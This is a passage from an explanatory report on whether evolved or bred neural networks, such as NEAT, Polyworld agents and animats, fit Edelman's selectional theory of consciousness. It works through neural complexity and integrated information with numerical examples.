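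Each lifetime also has only one round of random variation, when the program draws the starting weights. *Breeding novel solutions in the brain* finds the same limitation in Edelman's original theory, although it adds that real brains gain and lose synapses throughout life. Medvid and colleagues mention a system by Erwan Plantec and others that can add and remove connections while it performs a task, which would allow new variants to appear as it learns.

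### Where a value signal could come from

Najarro and Risi's rules receive no reward, so they have no direct way to strengthen the synapses that led to a good result. The robot's inputs include its speed, and its fitness was the distance it walked, so evolved rules might respond to progress indirectly. Even so, the network has no counterpart to the signal that a value system broadcasts widely.

Other evolved networks do use such a signal. In *Provably Sub-Linear Two-Timescale NeuroEvolution with Online Plasticity*, NEAT evolves only the wiring. The weights start at random in each trial and change by

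Δw = ηβrxy

where x and y are the activities of the two neurons, r is the reward, and η and β set the size of the change. If x is 0.8, y is 0.5 and ηβ is 0.1, a reward of 1 strengthens the connection by 0.04 and a reward of −1 weakens it by the same amount. This version reached higher final fitness than ordinary NEAT on four control tasks.

Reward often arrives after the activity that led to it, so *Big Brains and Changing Environments* (2026) gives each connection a trace, e, which grows when its two neurons are active together and then fades. The weight changes by R × η × e, where R is the current reward minus its recent average. Suppose joint activity sets the trace to 0.8, and the trace halves at each of the next two steps while the neurons are silent. If R is then 0.5 and η is 0.1, the weight rises by 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.01. Subtracting the average makes the weight respond to unusually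 good or bad results. The trace serves the same purpose as the modifying substance in Darwin III.

This closely matches how Darwin III's connections learn, but the reward still comes from the environment's program. *Personality Requires Struggle* (2026) gives separate rewards to different modules of an evolved chess player, and its designers wrote those rewards too. For example, the memory module is rewarded when results improve between the first and second halves of a game. *AutoHebb* (2026) uses a control signal to govern its Hebbian updates, but it sets its fixed weights by gradient descent rather than population selection.

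An older experiment, described by Leung and colleagues, comes closer to an evolved value system. Andrea Soltoggio and others evolved networks for a T-shaped maze with changing rewards. The networks used neuromodulation, in which certain neurons control how readily other connections change. Evolution can therefore shape a learning signal inside the network, as it shaped the evaluation network of Ackley and Littman's creatures, and that signal can act on Hebbian connections.

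### Groups and reentry

All these systems change at the level of the single synapse. Najarro and Risi's robot controller has layers of 128, 64 and 8 neurons, with no connections between neurons in the same layer, so it can't contain strongly interconnected groups. The chess player's modules are larger units, but the designers gave them different jobs, so they are not variants competing to do the same one.

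The robot controller also lacks reentry, since its signals travel only from input to output. The robot's movements affect what its sensors detect next, but that loop runs through the simulated world. Dittrich and colleagues use feedforward networks too, and suggest adding recurrent connections in future work.

Medvid and colleagues' networks have recurrent connections. On the pole task, evolution produced networks with about 100 neurons and around 300 connections, which might be large enough to contain small clusters that signal each other. The researchers measured how well the networks balanced the pole but did not look for such clusters. The agents of Polyworld, a simulated ecosystem, also combine evolved recurrent wiring with Hebbian learning.

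### Networks with frozen weights

Dittrich and colleagues note that robot engineers usually train a network and then fix its weights for use. NEAT's pole balancers, AmoebaNet and the finished Capture the Flag agents all work this way. Such a network's responses still vary with its inputs, but its connections do not change strength as a result. No somatic selection therefore occurs inside it during operation, even if selection was used to produce it.

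A network with frozen weights can still change its behaviour. Leung and colleagues' LSTM has 120 numbers that change as it runs, recording some of its recent past. *Multi-Behavioral Evolved Substrates Through Neuromodulation and Activation Selection* (2026) evolves one network for several tasks and switches between them with four signals named after brain chemicals such as dopamine. These signals alter how sensitive the network's neurons are, and can shut some off, without changing the weights. Selecting which parts respond can resemble the process in Edelman's theory, except that using a part successfully does not make it stronger for next time.

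Training by gradient descent might count as a form of selection before the weights are frozen. Erden and Faltings (2025) suggest in *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* that the random starting weights provide a pool of variation, and that training amplifies the useful patterns in it and weakens others. On this view too, there is only one round of variation and selection. Adding new variation to a trained network risks the catastrophic forgetting that PathNet was designed to avoid.

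## Networks bred for neural complexity in Edelman's own group

Edelman's own group also bred networks and studied their neural complexity. This measure of a network's internal activity, which Tononi, Sporns and Edelman introduced in 1994, quantifies the mixture of integration and specialisation that Edelman's theory requires of the dynamic core. Sporns, Tononi and Edelman (2000), in *Theoretical Neuroanatomy*, selected wiring diagrams for high complexity rather than for performance on a task, and compared them with real cortex. Seth and Edelman (2004), in *Environment and behavior influence the complexity of evolved neural networks*, bred controllers for a simulated head and eye, then measured how complex their activity had become.

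### Entropy, integration and complexity

The calculation starts from entropy, which measures how unpredictable a system's state is:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of the system's i-th possible state, and entropy is measured in bits. A unit that is on half the time has an entropy of 1 bit. If it is on 90% of the time, its entropy is only about 0.47 bits, because always guessing "on" would usually be right.

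Integration is the difference between the entropies of the separate units, added together, and the entropy of the whole network:

I = Σ Hᵢ − H

If the units vary independently, the two amounts are equal and integration is zero. If the state of one unit helps to predict another's, the whole network is more predictable than its units taken separately, and integration is positive.

For neural complexity, the researcher divides the network into a subset of units and the rest. The mutual information between these two parts is the entropy of one plus the entropy of the other, minus the entropy of the whole. It measures how much an observer could learn about one part from the other. The researcher averages it over all subsets of the same size, then adds up the averages for every size up to half the network:

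C_N = Σ ⟨H(Xₖ) + H(X − Xₖ) − H(X)⟩, for k = 1 to n/2

X is the whole network of n units, Xₖ is a subset of k units, and the angle brackets stand for the average over all such subsets.

### Four units wired three ways

Suppose a network has four units, A, B, C and D, each on half the time. The units might all vary independently, all match each other, or form two independent pairs, with A always matching B and C always matching D.

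| Network | Entropy | Integration | Mutual information, one unit and the rest | Mutual information, two units and the other two | Neural complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 4 bits | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All identical | 1 bit | 3 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Two identical pairs | 2 bits | 2 bits | 1 bit | 4/3 bits | 7/3 bits |

In the paired network, A's state can be inferred from B's, so any single unit shares 1 bit with the rest. Of the six possible two-unit subsets, AB and CD share nothing with the remaining units. The other four take one unit from each pair, so the state of the remaining units can be inferred completely, and each subset shares 2 bits with them. The average over the six is 8/6, or 4/3 bits. Selecting for entropy would keep the independent network, selecting for integration would keep the identical one, and selecting for complexity would keep the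 paired one.

*A Graph Theoretic Interpretation of Neural Complexity* (Barnett, Buckley and Bullock, 2010) uses a version of the sum that gives half as much weight to splits into equal halves. Under it, the three networks score 0, 1.5 and 5/3 bits, so their order is the same.

*Using Pareto optimality to explore the topology and dynamics of the human connectome* describes complexity as high when units are mostly independent in small subsets and increasingly dependent in larger ones. The network of pairs fits this description. Its integration averages a third of a bit in subsets of two, 1 bit in subsets of three and 2 bits in the whole network. In the network of identical units, integration rises evenly from 1 to 2 to 3 bits.

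The paired network scores highest even though its two halves are independent of each other. Linking the two pairs so that they agreed three-quarters of the time instead of half would lower neural complexity from 2.33 bits to about 2.27. The measure averages over many ways of dividing a network, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the network is integrated as a whole. Integrated information, a later measure, addresses this weakness.

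### Scoring a wiring diagram

A graph, in this sense, is a set of units and the one-way connections between them. It has no entropy until somebody specifies how its units behave. In the model from 1994, each unit's activity is a weighted sum of the activity of the units that connect to it, plus random noise. The noise follows a bell curve, which makes the entropy easy to calculate:

H = ½ ln[(2πe)ⁿ |Ω|]

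Ω is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each pair of units varies together, and |Ω| is its determinant. The natural logarithm, ln, gives the result in nats, each about 1.44 bits. If two units each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.6, the determinant is 1 − 0.6², or 0.64, and their integration is −½ log₂ 0.64, or about 0.32 bits. With no correlation, the determinant would be 1 and the integration zero.

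A program can therefore score a graph from its connections without running a long simulation. This helps with breeding, which may require thousands of scores.

Neural complexity is harder to calculate from recordings of a real brain. *Stimulus Set Meaningfulness and Neurophysiological Differentiation* calculated it from brain scans of people watching a film, a scrambled version of the film and television noise. Even 80 brain regions can be split into two sets of 40 in more than 10²² ways, so the researchers used 10,000 random splits instead of every possible one.

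### Selecting graphs

Sporns and colleagues varied the wiring of graphs and selected among them with an evolutionary algorithm. In separate searches, they selected for entropy, for integration and for complexity.

Selection for entropy favours wiring that leaves the units' activity as independent as possible, while selection for integration favours wiring that makes the units depend on each other. Neither criterion rewards a graph for combining specialised parts with cooperation between them.

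The graphs selected for complexity developed densely linked groups of units, with sparse, reciprocal connections between the groups. The program contained no instruction to form groups or to connect them in both directions.

This wiring looks very like Edelman's picture of neuronal groups joined by reentry. The resemblance is to be expected, because he and his colleagues had designed the measure to capture what they thought was special about the cortex, and had already shown in 1994 that wiring modelled on the cortex scored highly. The search added to that result by starting from the score and arriving at the wiring, but it did not show independently that a conscious brain needs such wiring.

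Sporns and colleagues also selected graphs while the graphs responded to input or produced output, and complexity rose in those searches too. They suggested that adapting to a rich sensory world and to varied demands on movement requires complex activity.

### Why reciprocal connections raise the score

Barnett and colleagues worked out mathematically how neural complexity depends on wiring. When connections are weak and units don't connect to themselves, the main part of the score is

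C_N ≈ (n + 1)/48 × Σ(wᵢⱼ² + wᵢⱼwⱼᵢ)

where wᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection from unit i to unit j, and the sum covers every ordered pair of units. The first term in the brackets counts every connection. The second is zero unless there is also a connection in the opposite direction.

Suppose four units have four connections, each with a weight of 0.2. If the connections form a one-way ring, the score is 5/48 × 4 × 0.04, or about 0.017 nats. If they form two reciprocal pairs instead, each connection contributes 0.08 rather than 0.04, and the score doubles to about 0.033. The score also depends on the number of connections, so a fair comparison of two wiring plans needs the same number in each.

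The signs of the weights also matter. If one unit excites another that inhibits it equally strongly, the second term cancels the first and the pair adds nothing. Two units that excite each other add the full amount, which fits Edelman and Gally's definition of reentry as an exchange between excitatory populations. But two units that inhibit each other add just as much, and that would not be reentry. The formula also counts connections between individual units, whereas reentry links populations.

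To the same approximation, integration equals the complexity score multiplied by 6/(n + 1), so replacing one-way links with reciprocal ones doubles both. Reciprocal connections are therefore not specific to complexity either. While connections were weak, selection for complexity and selection for integration would favor similar wiring. The two criteria would differ only in finer details of the wiring, or when connections were stronger.

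The next most important detail is the number of triangles, which are sets of three units with a connection between each pair. Barnett and colleagues identified two kinds that raise complexity when the average weight is positive. In one, the connections form a loop. In the other, one unit connects to a second both directly and through the third.

Densely linked groups contain many triangles. Barnett and colleagues illustrated a related point with units arranged in a ring, where nearby units are more likely to connect. Suppose each unit has four outgoing connections on average. If the chance of a connection falls by 40% with each step round the ring, their formulas for a large network give one reciprocal pair and about six triangles of the relevant kinds per unit. If it falls by only 10% per step, the formulas give about 0.2 pairs and 1.6 triangles. Local wiring therefore produces both features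 that raise complexity, even when chance determines each connection.

Barnett and colleagues also found an error in how the 1994 model calculated covariance. They could correct it, but they thought the corrected model was unrealistic and probably didn't support the ideas behind the measure. They replaced the model with one in which activity changes continuously rather than in steps, and the formula above comes from that version. The error weakens the graph selection results to the extent that their scores relied on the same calculation. The continuous model still supports the general finding about reciprocal connections.

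### Comparison with real cortex

Anatomists can summarise the wiring of the cortex in a connection matrix, a table that records which areas send fibres to which others. dkNET, a directory of research resources, lists two versions of the macaque visual cortex matrix that Sporns and colleagues used. One has 30 areas and 311 connections, and the other has 32 areas and 320 connections. Both contain roughly a third of the possible connections.

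Sporns and colleagues found that connection matrices from the macaque visual cortex and the cat cortex resembled the graphs selected for complexity more closely than those selected for entropy or integration. Both matrices contained distinct groups of areas with connections between them. When the researchers treated the matrices as working networks, the activity had high complexity and formed coherent clusters.

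Natural selection could have produced this resemblance without favouring complexity. Long nerve fibres take up space and use energy, so a brain may save both by connecting mostly nearby areas. *Distance-dependent connectivity in the brain facilitates high dynamical and structural complexity* (2025), which still uses the 1994 measure, links such wiring to high complexity. Evolution could have selected for complexity because it is useful, or complexity could be a by-product of wiring that saves space and energy.

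In *Functional complexity emerging from anatomical constraints in the brain*, Zamora-López, Chen and colleagues (2016) criticised neural complexity as a measure and preferred one based on how evenly the correlations between areas spread across their possible range. They emphasised that the brain's wiring is divided into modules and has "rich clubs", sets of highly connected areas that also connect strongly to each other.

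### Evolving control of a head and an eye

Seth and Edelman evolved networks to fixate a target, which means pointing the gaze at it, rather than selecting directly for complexity. They then examined the activity of the successful networks.

Controlling a head and an eye together is harder than moving an eye alone. Gaze direction is the angle of the head plus the angle of the eye within it. To look at something 30 degrees to the right, a controller could turn the eye the whole way, or turn the head 20 degrees and the eye 10. If the head keeps moving after the gaze reaches the target, the eye has to turn back by the same amount to stay on it. Darwin III's four-jointed arm posed a similar problem.

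Seth and Edelman evolved network controllers under simple and rich conditions, varying both the environment and the phenotype, here the simulated head and eye that the network controlled. The networks from rich conditions behaved more flexibly, coped better with disruption and had higher neural complexity. Their complexity depended on both the environment and the phenotype.

This was a better test of the measure than breeding graphs for complexity, since a search that selects for complexity will tend to find it. Here the networks had to fixate targets, and complexity accompanied their success. This result fits the suggestion by Sporns and colleagues that rich surroundings and varied movement call for complex activity.

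Seth and Edelman cautiously concluded that complex activity "can accompany adaptive behavior in rich environmental and phenotypic conditions". They described the results as consistent with the idea that neural complexity is a common feature of adaptive nervous systems. The experiment did not establish that complexity made the networks flexible, because both might have resulted from another feature of the rich conditions, such as a need to respond to more combinations of signals.

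Breeding two populations under the same rich conditions, but penalising complexity in one, could test whether the task requires complexity. If the penalised networks fixated targets just as well and were just as robust, complexity would not be necessary for the task. If they did worse however long evolution continued, that would suggest complexity helps.

Another difficulty is that researchers calculate neural complexity from a network's activity, which depends partly on its input. The same network may produce more varied activity in a varied environment than in a simple one. To isolate the contribution of the evolved wiring, researchers have to record the evolved and comparison networks in the same environment and with the same body. Even then, the result would apply only to the task and type of simulated body tested.

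Researchers define "neural complexity" differently, so comparisons with other evolutionary experiments need some care. Heesom-Green, Shock and Nitschke (2025), in *Energy Costs and Neural Complexity Evolution in Changing Environments*, also studied how the environment shapes evolved networks, but they defined neural complexity as network size and structure. Size alone does not raise the measure that Edelman's group used, because a network whose units all vary independently scores zero however large it is.

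### What the breeding contributed

Both studies used population selection. The variants were separate networks, a program outside them calculated their scores, and the search worked by selecting between networks. The graph study's fitness score is unusual in this report because it came from a theory of consciousness. Sporns and colleagues bred for a property that the theory associates with the dynamic core.

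Both studies used breeding to find out what kind of wiring has high neural complexity, and neither made breeding a condition of consciousness. Neural complexity depends on how the finished network behaves, not on how the network was made. If an engineer drew one of the winning graphs by hand and gave it the same weights and noise, it would have the same complexity. A program that improved a single graph by changing one connection at a time might also find the same wiring, without a population.

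A high complexity score does not establish that a network has a dynamic core, because Tononi and Edelman also set conditions on a core's timing and boundary that the score does not test. A researcher looking for a core in an evolved controller would have to find a cluster of groups that met those conditions and follow how its membership changed as the controller acted.

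## Polyworld and the animats: do evolved brains become more integrated?

Polyworld is a simulated world in which artificial animals eat, fight, mate and die, and their neural networks evolve as a result. Its creator, Larry Yaeger, worked with Olaf Sporns to find out whether brains in Polyworld become more complex over many generations. Sporns had previously selected graphs for complexity with Edelman. Other researchers evolved much smaller creatures called animats and measured their integrated information, which is how far a system's causal structure exceeds that of its parts. In most of these experiments, selection acted on behaviour and the researchers measured the networks afterwards, as in Seth and Edelman's work with the head and eye.

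### Life and death in Polyworld

A Polyworld agent sees the scene from its own position as a row of pixels. Its network controls seven behaviours, including moving, eating, attacking and mating. Actions use energy, which the agent must replace by eating food or by killing and eating another agent. Two agents have offspring if they meet while both are trying to mate.

The genome describes groups of neurons rather than single connections. Genes set the size of each group, how densely the groups connect and how fast the connections learn. Hebbian learning then changes the connections throughout the agent's life. Some details of the wiring are random, so agents with the same genome can have slightly different brains. Polyworld therefore combines a compact genome with variation between individuals, as Edelman's theory does. But the learning rule depends only on the neurons' activity, with no value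 system to guide it.

In normal operation, Polyworld's agents leave descendants if they find food and mates. Their fitness emerges from survival, as it did for Ackley and Littman's creatures, and no program scores them. NEAT's pole balancers were selected using a formula that people had written.

The difference is not absolute. Yaeger and Sporns, in *Evolution of Neural Structure and Complexity in a Computational Ecology*, describe ten simulations in which a designer's score still partly determined which agents bred and which died. If a population became too small to sustain itself, the program bred replacements from agents that scored well for long life, eating, movement and reproduction. This happened early on in half the runs. Once a population reached its limit of 300, the program killed the lowest-scoring agent to make room for each birth. Even without such a score, the designers of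 a simulated world decide where food grows and how much energy each action uses.

Over 10,000 time steps, connections became denser, learning rates rose, and neural complexity increased by a modest but statistically significant amount. However, the first agents had very simple networks, so random changes alone might have made their descendants more complex. John Maynard Smith had called this the "obvious and uninteresting explanation" for the growth of complexity in the history of life.

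### Evolution with natural selection switched off

In *How evolution guides complexity*, Yaeger (2009) tested Maynard Smith's explanation with pairs of simulations. The first of each pair ran normally while the program recorded every birth and death. In the second, the program killed a random agent whenever one had died in the first. Whenever two agents had mated in the first, it bred two random agents and put their child in a random place. Both populations had the same number of births and deaths, but in the second an agent's behaviour had no effect on whether it left descendants.

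Yaeger ran ten pairs of runs, each lasting 30,000 time steps, or about 400 generations. Every run began with the same simple genome, and a population with that genome would have died out without evolving. He measured a simplified version of neural complexity, which compares each neuron with the rest of the network but leaves out larger subsets.

At first, complexity rose faster under natural selection than in populations evolving at random. By about step 4,000 the difference was no longer statistically significant, and at about step 7,000 the random populations overtook the naturally selected ones, most of which had levelled off by then. Yaeger's explanation is that their networks had become good enough for a simple world, so most further mutations did harm and selection kept complexity roughly constant. In several runs a better network later appeared and spread, and complexity rose again.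 In the random populations, nothing weeded out harmful mutations, and complexity kept rising until about step 10,000, when mutation had thoroughly scrambled the genomes.

Chance alone produced a larger increase in complexity than the normal runs did, so comparing only the first and last generations of the normal runs could mislead a researcher into crediting natural selection with the whole increase. The early part of the runs is better evidence for selection, because complexity then rose faster than chance could explain.

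Yaeger also measured how well the agents foraged. Two patches at opposite ends of the world produced 80% and 20% of the food. If the agents forage efficiently, about 80 of every 100 will live in the richer patch. The naturally selected populations approached this distribution by about step 4,000 and changed little after step 7,000. Their complexity rose and levelled off over the same period. The random populations never distributed themselves this way, even as their networks became more complex.

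### Selecting for complexity itself

In a third kind of simulation, Yaeger replaced natural selection with a genetic algorithm that used complexity as its fitness score. When an agent died, the program calculated its complexity. It kept a list of the 30 or so highest scorers so far and bred new agents from that list. Complexity reached about 0.9, compared with 0.25 to 0.35 at the end of the other runs.

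These agents did not look for food and showed no sign of seeking mates. At one stage most of them turned in tight circles. Yaeger noted that spinning gives an agent a constantly changing view in which neighbouring pixels are still related, and this mixture of variety and correlation raises complexity throughout the network. The agents' behaviour later became more varied, but they still did not look for food.

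He concluded that neural complexity was associated with behavioural adaptation only when the complexity arose through natural selection, not by chance or direct optimisation. The evidence on direct optimisation is weaker because his published comparison includes only one directly optimised run.

Sporns and Max Lungarella had got a different result when they evolved a robotic arm for maximum complexity. The arm became as good at grasping a moving block as one evolved for grasping. Yaeger attributed this to the arm's surroundings, which, apart from the block, were empty or filled with random noise. The arm could get structured input only by attending to the block, whereas a Polyworld agent could get it by spinning. If he is right, selecting for complexity produces useful behaviour only where that behaviour is also a good source of complex input.

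Even in the naturally selected populations, complexity may only have accompanied better foraging without causing it, as in Seth and Edelman's experiment.

### Integrated information in a pair of units

Neural complexity measures how units vary together at the same moment, while integrated information, written Φ (phi), depends on how a system changes from one moment to the next. In *Integrated information increases with fitness in the evolution of animats*, Edlund, Chaumont and colleagues (2011) used a version of Φ based on how well a system's present state reveals its previous state. It equals the total uncertainty about the past that remains when each part is considered alone, minus the uncertainty that remains when the system is considered as a whole.

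Suppose two units, A and B, each start on or off at random.

| What happens at the next step | Uncertainty left, parts considered alone | Uncertainty left, whole system | Φ in 2011 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each unit keeps its value | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| The units swap values | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| B copies A, and A takes a new random value | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |

When the units swap values, A's present value is B's past value and carries no information about A's own past. The same holds for B, so neither unit's past can be inferred from that unit alone, though both can be inferred from the pair. In all three cases, the two units are independent at any single moment, so their neural complexity is always zero.

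For a larger system, the researcher tries every way of dividing it and uses the division that loses the least information, after adjusting for the sizes of the parts. A network with one disconnected unit scores zero because separating that unit loses no information. Researchers therefore look for the main complex, the subset of units with the highest score. There are 115,975 ways to divide ten units and more than 10 billion ways to divide 16, so exact calculations are practical only for very small networks.

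The last row of the table shows that the 2011 version gives some credit to one-way influence. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi, 2014) introduced a stricter version. It cuts connections in one direction at a time, and a system scores zero if any part of it cannot both affect the rest and be affected by it. Swapping passes this test, but one-way copying does not. Requiring two-way influence brings the measure closer to reentry, although reentry links populations of neurons, whereas two single units can satisfy the measure.

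### Animats in a maze

Edlund and colleagues gave each animat 12 binary units: six sensors, two motors and four internal units. The animat had to pass through a series of walls, each with one door. In each doorway, a sensor indicated whether the next door lay to the right. This signal disappeared when the animat moved on, so the animat had to remember it to use it. The researchers evolved populations of 300 genomes for 50,000 generations and repeated the experiment 64 times.

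Integrated information rose as the animats improved. Across the 64 runs, the best version of the measure had a rank correlation of 0.94 with final fitness, where 1 would mean that the runs ranked in the same order on both. Part of this correlation may reflect a gap between animats that had evolved a memory for the hint and those that had not. Simpler measures of information processing also rose with fitness. Edlund and colleagues suggested that integrated information might be the better guide when a task needs memory.

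Highly integrated networks were difficult to evolve, though, and the main complex usually contained only sensors and motors. The best animat reached 88% of the maximum fitness, compared with 93% for a controller the researchers wrote by hand. It relied mainly on a feedforward circuit and a single internal unit that kept its value through a link to itself. Another animat, with a feedback loop between its memory and its motors, reached 74%. The best result did not depend on such a loop, but two animats are too few to compare the designs.

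### Falling blocks

Three years later, *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats* (Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues, 2014) used the stricter measure to compare easier and harder environments. Each animat had two sensors, four hidden units and two motors. Blocks of different sizes fell one at a time, drifting left or right, and the animat had to move sideways to catch some sizes and avoid others. Its fitness was the proportion of 128 blocks that it correctly caught or avoided. Each population of 100 animats started without connections and evolved for 60,000 generations. The researchers ran 50 populations on each of four tasks and traced one line of ancestors in each population.

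The two sensors had a gap between them, so only a block at least three units wide could activate both at once. In the first task, the animat had to avoid any block that did so. In the second, neither block size could activate both sensors at once, so the animat had to combine readings from different moments to judge the size. The fourth task required a memory of at least three time steps.

| Task | Sizes to catch | Sizes to avoid | Average success at the end | Average correlation between fitness and Φ |
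|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 94.2% | 0.11 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 94.0% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 | 82.9% | 0.27 |
| 4 | 3 and 6 | 4 and 5 | 79.5% | 0.50 |

Integrated information reached higher average values in the second, third and fourth tasks than in the first. On the first task, thirteen populations produced perfect animats, seven with no integrated information and six with some. On the fourth task, all eight populations that passed 90% had integrated networks, and the best animat without integration reached 89.8%.

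Albantakis and colleagues also made the first task harder by disabling a sensor or a motor. Each change forced the animats to rely more on memory and led to higher integrated information. Random errors in 1% of sensor readings also made the task harder, but did not raise integrated information on average.

Chance is a less likely explanation for the animat results than for Polyworld's. When animats reproduced at random, only a few unstable connections appeared, and existing networks fell apart in fewer than 1,000 generations.

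The small size of the networks probably mattered a great deal. With only four hidden units, feedback lets a network keep information for longer and combine it in more ways. Albantakis and colleagues acknowledged that a network with no integrated information could in principle solve any of these tasks, given enough units and time. The behaviour therefore did not require integration, which evolved because it was an efficient way to fit memory into a small network.

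Among all the perfect solutions to the first task, integrated networks also produced more patterns of behaviour than networks without integration (332 against 44). Albantakis and colleagues suggested that such varied populations might adapt faster to change. Edelman also thought it useful for different structures to do the same job, but he meant structures within one brain, whereas this count is across different animats.

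Other animats can also make an environment demanding. *How cognitive and environmental constraints influence the reliability of simulated animats* tested animats in groups and found that integrated information was lower when an animat's fitness did not depend on interactions with others.

### When a larger network costs energy

Real brains use a lot of energy, but Yaeger left the energy use of neurons and synapses out of his 2009 experiments to simplify the analysis. Albantakis and colleagues limited the number of units but did not penalize networks for using them. In November 2025, Heesom-Green and colleagues tested networks that could grow but were penalized for their size.

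Their agents searched a grid for food and learned which colours were safe to eat. Each trial had one to four seasons, and the safe colours changed between seasons. NEAT evolved the wiring over 400 generations, and reinforcement learning adjusted the weights during each agent's life. Larger networks used more energy at every step in one set of experiments, while in the other, size didn't affect energy use.

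Without the extra energy demand, the number of seasons had no significant effect on the networks. With it, agents that experienced four seasons evolved smaller networks than those that experienced one or two. They also ate less well, so they had less energy to support a large network. This agrees with the expensive brain hypothesis, which holds that an animal can sustain a larger brain only if it takes in more energy or uses less elsewhere. It goes against the idea that changing conditions favour larger brains because larger brains make animals more adaptable.

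These results do not contradict the animat studies, because Heesom-Green and colleagues use "neural complexity" to mean network size and structure. Their networks were also feedforward, so the stricter version of integrated information would be zero for all of them.

Their structural score divides the smaller of two values by the larger. The values are modularity, the extent to which a network separates into clusters, and efficiency, which is higher when signals can travel between nodes in fewer steps. The score therefore measures how balanced the two are, even if both are low. A network with 0.1 for both scores a perfect 1, while a network with 0.4 for one and 0.8 for the other scores 0.5.

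The researchers also ran a control like Yaeger's, in which they assigned fitness at random. Networks of a given size had similar structural scores whether or not they had evolved for the task. Their structure may therefore have been mostly a by-product of size and the way mutations added connections.

### Is a rising measure evidence of experience?

A sceptic could accept all these results and still doubt that any of the creatures had experiences. Whether the measurements bear on consciousness depends on the theory used to interpret them.

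Tononi's (2004) *An information integration theory of consciousness* proposed that Φ, the measure used in integrated information theory, measures how much consciousness a system has. Oizumi and colleagues went further and identified an experience with a particular kind of integrated causal structure. If the theory is right, a task that favours integrated networks also favours consciousness. The essay *Consciousness* cites the animats in explaining why consciousness evolved. Albantakis and colleagues made the same connection, but made it conditional on the theory being correct.

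The experiments cannot establish that condition. An animat leaves descendants because it catches the right blocks, and it would leave just as many if its integrated network had no experience. The results are evidence about when integration is useful, and they would be the same whether the theory was true or false.

Evidence for the theory has to come from cases where researchers have another way to judge consciousness, such as people who are awake, asleep or in a coma. *Illuminating consciousness*, a review from May 2026, reports that measures of irreducible information from brain imaging correlate with levels of arousal. It also notes that critics consider some of the theory's claims unfalsifiable and that some have called the theory pseudoscience. Even a strong correlation in human brains would not show that the measure means the same thing in a network of eight units.

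Edelman, Gally and Baars held that no measure of integration could account for consciousness on its own. Their view and Tononi's share an origin. According to *Decoding the circuitry of consciousness*, integrated information theory developed from the dynamic core hypothesis and generalised it. Unlike the earlier hypothesis, it does not specify a particular biological structure.

An animat's four hidden units could satisfy the mathematical definition of integration, but they could not form even one neuronal group of the size Edelman described. Polyworld's networks are a better candidate because they could have up to 217 neurons, arranged in groups, with connections that changed through experience. But the agents with the highest complexity scores ignored their food, so a high score does not guarantee the link between perception and value that Edelman's theory requires.

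## Which kind of selection the theory ties to consciousness

The first two rows of this table describe natural selection and the brain as Edelman understood it. The other rows describe the main artificial systems covered so far.

| System | What varies? | Separate networks or parts of one? | What judges the variants? | How does success carry on? | Do variants signal each other while acting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
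| Evolution among animals | Inherited traits | Separate animals | Survival and reproduction | Copying | Only through the world |
| A brain, in Edelman's theory | Neuronal groups and their synapses | Parts of one | Inherited value systems | Strengthening | Yes, through reentry |
| Darwin III | Connection strengths | Parts of one | Built-in value circuits | Strengthening | Yes |
| NEAT | Weights and wiring | Separate | A score from outside | Copying | No |
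| AmoebaNet | Cell designs | Separate | Accuracy after training | Copying designs without weights | No |
| Population-based training | Weights and training settings | Separate | A score from outside | Copying trained weights and settings | No |
| Capture the Flag agents | Weights, settings and internal rewards | Separate | Chance of winning | Copying all three | Only through the game |
| Evolution strategies for language models | Noise added to the weights | Separate altered copies | A score from outside | Averaging into one network | No |
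| PathNet | Pathways | Parts of one | Accuracy or game score | Copying lists of modules, plus gradient descent | No |
| Evolved merging recipes | Proportions or layers | Separate merged models | Score on test problems | Shifting the search | No |
| Najarro and Risi's learning rules | Coefficients of the rules | Separate | Reward over a lifetime | Averaging | No |
| Graphs bred for complexity | Wiring | Separate | Neural complexity | Copying | No |
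| Head-and-eye controllers | Control networks | Separate | Fixating a target | Copying | No |
| Polyworld | Genomes for groups of neurons | Separate | Mostly survival and mating | Copying | Only through the world |
| Animats | Genomes | Separate | Score on a task | Copying | No |

Most of the artificial systems resemble evolution among animals. Only Darwin III resembles the brain on every question.

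The comparison does not settle which process consciousness depends on. None of the works discussed here asks directly whether breeding networks could make them conscious in Edelman's sense. Edelman and his colleagues wrote about animals and about artifacts they might design, while most of the engineers wrote about performance. Their texts support at least four readings:

- Only somatic selection counts, because selection, reentry and the dynamic core all occur within one individual.
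- Population selection can do the work of evolution. It can supply anatomy and values, but it does not by itself make a network conscious.
- Only the resulting organisation matters, however it came about.
- A conscious system must work by selection while it operates.

### Selection within one individual

Edelman's own writing gives the strongest support to the view that somatic selection is the kind that matters for consciousness. Edelman and colleagues argued that a theory of consciousness has to explain how brains cope with endless novelty. The contents of consciousness combine memories with signals from an unpredictable world. Edelman and colleagues thought it implausible that evolution could have produced a mechanism to govern all this by instruction, so they concluded that the theory must be selectional. In their account, selection also occurs within the dynamic core, constrained by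 the value systems.

Experience affects what the core can distinguish. In *A Universe of Consciousness* (2000), Edelman and Tononi describe each state of the core as a point in a space with one dimension for each participating neuronal group, and suggest there may be between a thousand and ten million such groups. Fehlinger (2000), in a mailing-list post that quotes Edelman's books, recounts their example of a wine drinker who at first can only tell wine from water but learns with practice to tell Cabernet from Pinot. Edelman and Tononi describe this learning as adding dimensions to the core. Somatic selection could add them by strengthening groups that respond differently to the two wines.

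Edelman also held that no one can have another individual's experiences. In a 2003 passage in the University at Buffalo course notes, he wrote that an animal's physical traits and life history enable it to know what it is like to be that animal. Edelman and colleagues trace the sense of self to signals from the moving body. When a person raises an arm, the brain compares the sensations it predicted with those that arrive, which helps it distinguish the person's own movements from someone else's.

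Population selection takes place between individuals. A NEAT program compares two networks after they have stopped balancing their poles, and neither receives any signal about the comparison. If only somatic selection counts, a researcher looking for consciousness in a bred network should look for selection inside the network rather than in the breeding.

Somatic selection cannot be sufficient for consciousness, though. The immune system selects among variant cells within one body throughout life, but it has no dynamic core, and Edelman did not conclude that it was conscious.

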